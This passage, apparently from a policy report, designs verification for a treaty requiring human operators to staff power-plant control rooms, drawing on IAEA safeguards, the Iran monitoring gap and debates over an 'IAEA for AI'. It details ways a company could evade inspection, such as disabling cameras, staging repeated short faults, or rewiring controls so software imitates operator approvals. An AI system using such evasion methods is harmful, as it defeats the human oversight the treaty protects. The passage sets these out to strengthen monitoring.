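| How many centrifuges Iran made | The centrifuges, in unknown numbers and places | A minimum, by counting those they find |
| Whether people staffed a past shift | Only the records and memories of it | Whatever someone recorded at the time |

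### A 90-day gap at the reference plant

Suppose a state quarrels with other parties to the staffing treaty, stops sending data from the reference plant and refuses to admit inspectors for 90 days. The gap covers 270 eight-hour shifts, each with five posts to fill. When inspectors return, they find five licensed people at working controls. Even if they visited every shift for a month, they would not learn whether anyone had staffed the 270 they missed. If nobody had, the number of unstaffed shifts would be almost five times the threshold of 55.

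The best evidence would be recordings that continued under seal during the dispute. Taking a picture of each post every minute for 90 days would produce 648,000 pictures, which would fit on a small disk. At 20 minutes per shift, a reviewer could go through all 270 shifts in 90 hours. That is manageable for one plant, so inspectors should review every shift rather than a sample. They would first have to check the recorder's seal and clock, and compare the pictures with hashes stored when they were taken.

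The camera design described earlier would undermine this, because the recorder could delete footage after two months to protect operators' privacy. After a 90-day gap, it would have erased the first 30 days, or 90 shifts, which is more than enough to hide 55 unstaffed ones. The recorder should therefore stop deleting footage as soon as it loses contact with the inspectorate.

If the recordings were missing, as at Karaj, inspectors would have to rely on weaker evidence.

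**Payroll.** The company's 26 operators could supply about 10,900 hours in 90 days, just over the number required. Payroll records could show that the company had paid them, but not that they had come to work. Even if it paid only for hours worked, with a 3% uncertainty in the total, inspectors could not reliably detect a shortage smaller than about 1,070 post-hours, equivalent to 27 completely unstaffed shifts.

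**Maintenance records.** Before a technician repairs a pump, an operator usually has to isolate it and sign a permit. If outside contractors did three such jobs a week, their own paperwork could provide evidence that one operator was present in each of at most 39 shifts. The other 231 shifts, including most nights and weekends, would have no such evidence.

Active licences would prove very little. The American rule requires operators to work seven eight-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licences active, so the company could keep all 26 active by filling 182 posts. That is the equivalent of 37 fully staffed shifts, and the company could leave the other 233 shifts empty.

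Private interviews could expose a complete withdrawal of staff, provided that the operators felt safe enough to talk, because they would remember if the company had told them to stay at home for a month. Interviews would be much less likely to reveal 55 empty shifts scattered over three months, especially if different people had stayed at home each time. Each operator should have worked about 52 shifts during the gap, and none could reliably say who was at the next desk on a particular night in the second week.

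Inspectors could also look for evidence collected by outsiders, although the grid company's meters would not show who was running the plant. Archived satellite images might show cars in the car park, but the operators' five cars would be hard to pick out among those of other staff, and ordinary images would not cover the night shift.

Without the recordings, inspectors could not confirm a plausible account of the gap, though they might be able to reject an implausible one. They would also have missed any live tests, such as unannounced visits and random numbers that operators must set on a dial, which no one can carry out afterwards.

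Inspectors could look for lasting effects of a gap in monitoring. The company might have installed new network connections or a second control room, so inspectors should repeat the original check of the plant's design, including the test in which they disconnect all the declared controls. The company might also have gained experience of running the plant with software alone. If the software ran the plant for 270 shifts without a failure, the company could be 95% confident that the software's failure rate was below 1.1% of shifts, or about one failure a month. After 55 shifts without a failure, the limit would be about one failure every six days. Inspectors could not undo that experience, but they could test whether the operators were still able to run the plant.

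A staffing gap is therefore less dangerous in one respect than a gap in nuclear safeguards. Uranium diverted during a gap remains a threat until someone finds it. If inspectors confirm that people have full control of the plant again, the 270 missing shifts matter mainly as evidence of whether the company can be trusted and how close it is to managing without its operators.

### Recording during a dispute

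A staffing treaty should require from the start that recording continue on site even when a state stops sending data abroad. Iran accepted such an arrangement in 2021, which suggests that a state may tolerate cameras for longer than it tolerates people viewing the footage. But the agency negotiated the arrangement just as the dispute reached a crisis, and it lapsed after four months. Iran then left requests to clarify the arrangement's status unanswered until a new agreement in September.

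It should also provide for at least two sealed recorders in different buildings, so that one fire or explosion could not destroy all the recordings. Inspectors would need to service the recorders, as the IAEA did every three months in Iran, and could check the seals, batteries and clocks without seeing any footage.

The recordings should become available on a fixed date. The release of Iran's recordings depended on reviving a political agreement, so they were of no use once that effort failed. For the reference plant, the treaty could let a state withhold footage for up to 90 days and then require it to hand over everything. The delay would give some protection to a state worried about attacks, because three-month-old pictures of a control room would be of little help in planning one. The state could also blank out the screens in the pictures.

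### Agreeing what a gap means

The treaty should classify shifts missing from the monitoring record as *unverified*, which implies no guilt. Counting them as staffed would let a company cheat just by disconnecting the cameras, while counting them as unstaffed could put an honest company in breach after a lightning strike. The IAEA's letter of 29 January made a similar distinction between being unable to conclude that there has been no diversion and finding that there has been one.

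Inspectors should count the missing shifts as unverified, regardless of who caused the gap. If a foreign air raid destroyed the recorders, the state would be blameless, but the inspectorate would know no more about those shifts than if the company had smashed the recorders itself. The cause should, however, affect how other governments respond.

The total should cover any twelve-month period, like the limit on unstaffed shifts. Otherwise a company could arrange a 17-day "fault" every quarter and hide 204 shifts a year without any one gap looking serious.

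### Setting a deadline

The threshold of 55 unstaffed shifts also suggests how long a gap can safely last. At three shifts a day, an 18-day gap covers 54 shifts, so it could not by itself hide 55 unstaffed ones, but a 19-day gap could. A state should therefore have to admit inspectors within 18 days of losing contact, at least to confirm that the sealed recorders are still working. If they are, the state could take the rest of its 90 days to release the footage. If it refuses the visit, or the recorders have failed, the inspectorate should have to report that it can no longer verify staffing at the plant.

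This is stricter than the one-month goal for detecting a complete withdrawal of staff, and it leaves little time for diplomacy. The case for making it automatic is that governments tend to wait. In June 2025, the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities that the Board had been asking about for years. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the Board then delayed the required report to the Security Council until September 2026 to give Iran time to change course, but cooperation did not improve.

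An automatic deadline could also provoke a state into leaving the treaty. Iran ended the Cairo agreement on the day of a Board resolution, so pressure can cause inspectors to lose access that they already have. A rule fixed in advance would at least make the report look less hostile, because no government would have to vote for it. The treaty could pause the duty to admit inspectors while fighting made visits dangerous, but the count of unverified shifts would have to continue.

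## Reaching a finding, and who would be trusted to make it

At the end of each year, the inspectorate would have to decide what its records, seals, visits and interviews showed about each plant, even though some evidence would be missing and some would conflict. The IAEA makes a similar judgement about every state under safeguards.

### How the IAEA reaches a conclusion

The analysts assigned to each state form a *state evaluation group*, which does most of the work. To help them find outside information, the agency runs a database. According to Krawec, it searches the web for nuclear keywords and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and estimates its relevance, then an analyst keeps or discards it.

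The group checks whether the state's reports are consistent with one another, then compares them with inspectors' findings and the outside information. If a state reports importing ten tonnes of uranium and the supplier reports exporting twelve, the group has to explain the two-tonne difference. It can start by asking the state, because someone may have mistyped a figure. If the answer is unconvincing, inspectors can measure the material again, take samples or request complementary access. Staff have to investigate any *anomaly*, the IAEA's term for an unusual condition that diversion could have caused, such as a broken seal.

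Other staff check the group's work. According to the IAEA, committees regularly review the evaluation reports, and each year the head of the safeguards department appoints teams to re-examine the evaluations of selected states.

To conclude that *declared* material remained in peaceful activities, the agency must find no sign that the state diverted any of it. For the broader conclusion, it must also find no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities in the state. A state that receives only the narrower conclusion has not necessarily done anything wrong, because the agency may still be evaluating it. The European Union said that for 2025, 75 states received the broader conclusion, and the agency was still evaluating 63 states that had accepted the Additional Protocol.

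Sometimes the IAEA draws no conclusion about a state. A Japan Atomic Energy Agency table lists 15 states without a conclusion for 2024 whose outdated agreements suspend the IAEA's right to inspect them. The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations in Vienna says in *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) that the IAEA drew no conclusion for 2025 about material at key Iranian facilities, including the highly enriched uranium.

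If a problem persists, the Director General takes it to the Board of Governors, which may ask for more investigation before acting. The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report a state to the Security Council if it finds the state in breach of its obligations. The model safeguards agreement also allows the Board to report a state when the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, as long as the state has had every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board.

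### A mixed file from the reference plant

Suppose the inspectorate has the following evidence about the reference plant after a year.

| Evidence | Finding it supports | Explanations to exclude first |
|---|---|---|
| The roster balances, with 26 people for 43,800 post-hours | The company employed enough licensed people | Another plant counted the same people; some of them did other work |
| One broken seal, on a cabinet behind the hand controls | Inspectors can no longer assume that the wiring is as they tested it | A repair, an accident, an emergency or a faulty seal |
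| 44 of 45 random visits found full staffing | Most shifts were staffed, and at least one was not | For the 44, a warning before the inspectors arrived; for the other, a medical emergency or an inspector's mistake |
| Command logs show approvals within a second of each proposal | Operators may be approving proposals without checking them | A clock error; a proposal that appeared earlier on another screen; a decision the operator had already made |

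A facility that passes 44 of 45 random visits could still have left much more than 2% of its shifts unstaffed. One unstaffed shift in 45 visits suggests about 24 in the whole year, but inspectors could be 95% confident only that there were fewer than about 110, twice the threshold of 55. If exactly 55 shifts had been unstaffed, 45 visits would have found one or none of them about a third of the time.

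Inspectors should therefore begin with the failed visit. If four operators were at their posts and the fifth had gone home ill an hour earlier, the company broke the rule but was probably not trying to run the plant without people. If all five posts were empty while the plant was producing electricity, software or someone elsewhere was running it. The cameras store two months of footage, so inspectors who acted at once could review about the last 180 shifts. At 20 minutes a shift, this would take one person about 60 hours. If all of those shifts were staffed, the company probably did not regularly leave posts empty during those two months, but inspectors still could not be sure about the rest of the year.

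The broken seal and the quick approvals may be unrelated, or both may be signs that someone rewired the cabinet so that software could imitate the operator's button. Inspectors could check whether approvals became faster after the seal broke. If operators typically took 20 seconds to approve a proposal before the break and less than a second afterwards, inspectors should ask for the plant to be stopped so that they can trace the wiring. If approvals took less than a second all year, the seal is probably irrelevant, and inspectors would learn more from private interviews and simulator tests.

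Suppose the follow-up turns up a sick operator, a technician's permit for work on the cabinet, hand controls that still work, and several operators who admit that they rarely read the proposals. The inspectorate could then report:

> One shift was unstaffed. The inspectorate found no indication that the company left other shifts unstaffed or used an undeclared control point. It cannot conclude that operators controlled the plant.

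This finding accepts the company's account of its staffing, except for one shift, and withholds the equivalent of the broader conclusion. Hasty approval would not in itself breach the sample obligation, which requires that an operator be able to refuse a proposal but sets no minimum time for considering it. Adding a minimum would not help much, because she could wait until the time had passed and then approve the proposal without considering it.

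A company might be content never to receive the broader conclusion, so withholding it should have consequences. The treaty could require more visits and simulator tests after one year without it, and a report to the other parties after two. A single shift missed through illness should remain a matter for the inspectorate and the company.

### Krawec's study of 24 nuclear tools

Krawec's 2026 study reviews 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, to identify which could help verify rules on AI. It looks for an equivalent of each tool in the development of AI models and in the computing hardware behind them. Krawec considered how technically complex each tool would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would be willing to introduce it, and how soon they could do so. The study discusses three tools in detail. It does not cover the staffing of power stations or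 other facilities, so the last column below is a hypothetical extension.

| IAEA tool | Krawec's version for AI | Krawec's rating | Possible version for staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | Public database of model releases, research, patents and chip shipments | High: researchers could build it without permission from states or developers | Job advertisements, redundancy notices and suppliers' claims about autonomous plants |
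| Voluntary reporting of facts that a state need not declare | Developers publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium: depends on companies' willingness | Companies publish the size of their crews |
| Itemised list of nuclear material | Confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low: needs a central body with power to demand it | Roster of every post and shift |

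These ratings measure how easily someone could introduce a tool, not how much cheating it would detect. For staffing, the easiest tool to introduce is a public database, which would probably also detect the least cheating. It might reveal that a company had dismissed half its operators, but a company that left its control room empty only at night would not disclose this. Researchers could still start a database now and use it to learn which plants are automating, years before any treaty.

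### Objections to an "IAEA for AI"

Krawec takes no position on whether the world needs an "IAEA for AI", an idea that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and others have supported. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn called nuclear non-proliferation the wrong framework for AI governance in the title of a 2024 article, and the title of Ian Stewart's 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* suggests that the IAEA model may not be the best one for regulating AI. According to Krawec, critics usually point to general differences in technology, enforceability and the role of states. Krawec replies that individual tools may be useful even if the institution as a whole is a poor model.

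In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, the AI policy researcher Brundage goes further and considers computing easier to monitor than nuclear technology, because the supply of advanced chips depends on one dominant manufacturer, TSMC, and one maker of the most advanced production machines, ASML. The objection about technology applies only partly to a staffing rule, because large power stations are easy to find and hard to move, although the software that might replace their operators is easy to copy and hide.

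A second difficulty is political. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, points out that governments founded the IAEA after the atomic bombings of 1945 had made the danger obvious, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when advanced AI might threaten global security. A staffing rule would need less agreement than a limit on AI development, since a government might also want trained operators in case of cyberattacks or software faults. But those reasons could justify only a few people on call, rather than five in every shift.

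Wasil's main concern is that enforcement depends on the Security Council, which acts only when its permanent members allow it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which verifies the ban on those weapons, suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021 after finding it in violation, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked stronger measures in the Council. Agreements can also collapse when a government changes its mind, as the United States did over the Iran nuclear deal.

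Wasil nevertheless thinks that inspectors are valuable because they provide information that rival governments can trust. The IAEA's report on Iran to the Security Council led to sanctions and then to the negotiations that produced the 2015 deal. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observes that almost no one doubted the agency's main findings there, but that this did not prevent the attacks. He concludes that an IAEA for AI might be necessary but would not be sufficient.

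Brundage also raises a "last mile" problem, which is more serious for a staffing rule. Inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment much more easily than they can tell whether a government has decided to build a bomb. Similarly, they might keep track of the largest data centres but fail to notice that a company had switched off a safety feature because it slowed down research. It is also hard to tell whether operators make their own decisions. Brundage suggests that trustworthy AI auditors might eventually help, but says nobody knows which risks they would work for. Until someone shows that they work for this one, an inspectorate should report on staffing and control separately, and admit when it can't reach a conclusion about control.

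### Binding the United States and China

Even if inspectors could answer every technical question, a structural objection would remain. Compulsory safeguards exist to prevent more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, so the five nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only through *voluntary-offer agreements*. According to JAEA's table, the IAEA's conclusions for 2024 covered ten selected facilities in total across these five states. The agreements also let a state withdraw material from safeguards.

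The IAEA's spending reflects this. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates about €1.5 million of regular funds in 2026 to the inspection divisions' work in all five states, compared with €10.5 million for safeguards in Iran. Another €1.4 million of planned work in the five states depends on voluntary contributions.

A staffing rule based on voluntary offers would be close to useless. A state with 100 power stations could open ten well-staffed ones to inspectors and automate the other 90. The reason for treating nuclear-weapon states differently under IAEA safeguards is unrelated to whether people run power stations, so a staffing treaty should apply the same rules to every party, including the United States and China.

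There are precedents for reciprocal verification. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States and China on the same terms as other parties, and Wasil notes that the OPCW can carry out a "challenge inspection" in any member state within 12 hours of giving notice. The INF missile treaty was also reciprocal.

Enforcement would need a different design, because both countries have a veto in the Security Council. The treaty could set out a series of steps for the other parties to take themselves. They might start with extra inspections at the company's expense, then publish the findings, and finally restrict sales of control equipment to that company. A party that retaliated by no longer staffing its own plants would destroy the rule it was trying to enforce.

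### Who could carry out the inspections

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) began work in the early 1990s. Each country had built an enrichment plant outside international safeguards, and neither had joined the NPT. Inspectors from each country check the other's facilities. The IAEA also inspects both countries, under an agreement with the two governments and ABACC.

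If the United States and China copied this arrangement, each would send inspectors to the other's control rooms. Both countries would have a reason to search carefully and would probably trust their own inspectors' findings, but they would also worry about spying. Argentina and Brazil started from a better position because their presidents had already toured each other's enrichment plants in the late 1980s.

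Cross-inspection could also fail if two rivals that both want to automate tacitly agree to overlook each other's empty control rooms. In Argentina and Brazil, the IAEA's own inspections reduce the risk of that kind of collusion. An American–Chinese scheme would need inspectors from other countries for the same reason.

Euratom has stronger legal powers. Under its 1957 treaty, inspectors from the European Commission can enter any place where they need to check nuclear material and speak to anyone whose job involves it. The Commission can punish a company directly, even by placing it under outside administration for up to four months. It used this power in 1990 against a German fuel manufacturer that had exported uranium without declaring it. Euratom inspection is also compulsory for civil nuclear material in France, although France is a nuclear-weapon state.

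Those powers would suit a staffing rule, because a company might remove the operators from its control room without its government's knowledge. But European companies and governments accept the Commission's decisions partly because they share a legal system and can appeal to a common court. The US and Chinese governments would be very unlikely to let a foreign official take over a power company.

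A new body could recruit people who understand industrial control systems, but it would have no reputation and no trained inspectors. The IAEA's introductory course takes six months, and 11 new inspectors completed it in the year to June 2025. Visiting each of 300 plants 45 times a year would require 255 inspectors, and training them would take more than 20 courses of that size.

The most promising option is probably a new body that uses cross-inspection, as ABACC does. At an American plant, for example, a team might be one Chinese inspector and one from a third country. Both would sign the report, and either could attach a dissent. A separate group of analysts would then review the evidence, as the IAEA's internal teams do, and publish the finding. Governments would decide how to respond but would not vote on the finding.

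### What it would cost

The IAEA's regular budget for verification is €171.4 million in 2026, the same as in 2025, and €150.1 million of it is for implementing safeguards. The IAEA lists another €40.2 million of planned verification work that the regular budget does not cover. Xinhua reported nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, so that year's regular verification budget works out to about €57,000 for each one.

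This is a crude average. It leaves out voluntary contributions, major capital projects, and the time states and companies spend preparing reports and receiving inspectors. But it includes satellite images, laboratory work and analysis at headquarters, so one more visit would not necessarily cost another €57,000. Verifications also vary greatly in length. In 2023 the IAEA spent 14,302 days in the field on 3,136 verifications, an average of about four and a half days each.

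At €57,000 a visit, 45 visits a year to each of 300 plants would cost about €770 million, or four and a half times the IAEA's verification budget. That is nearly €2.6 million per plant, more than the roughly €2.1 million it would cost to employ the plant's 26 operators, assuming €80,000 a year for each. Four visits a year would cost €228,000 per plant, or €68 million for all 300, plus the cost of the cameras and reviewing their footage. Inspectors checking staffing would not need laboratories for plutonium samples, so their visits might be cheaper, though network specialists could command higher salaries.

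Collecting the money could be harder than justifying the amount. *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, from APLN, an Asia-Pacific network on nuclear risks, reports that the United States and China account for 45% of the IAEA's budget and have increasingly failed to pay on time. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* put outstanding contributions at €124.2 million, nearly a third of the amount due for 2025. In June 2026 the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August, according to the *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026).

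If an inspectorate relied on the same two governments for money, either could pressure it by paying late and forcing it to cut back inspections. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) supported raising the IAEA's cash reserve to one-twelfth of its annual regular budget, enough for about a month. A staffing inspectorate should hold at least a year's money in reserve, because a 19-day interruption would be long enough to hide 55 unstaffed shifts. It could raise the money by charging a fee for each declared plant, payable a year in advance. A government could still forbid its companies to pay, but the inspectorate would then have a year to respond before it had to cancel any visits.
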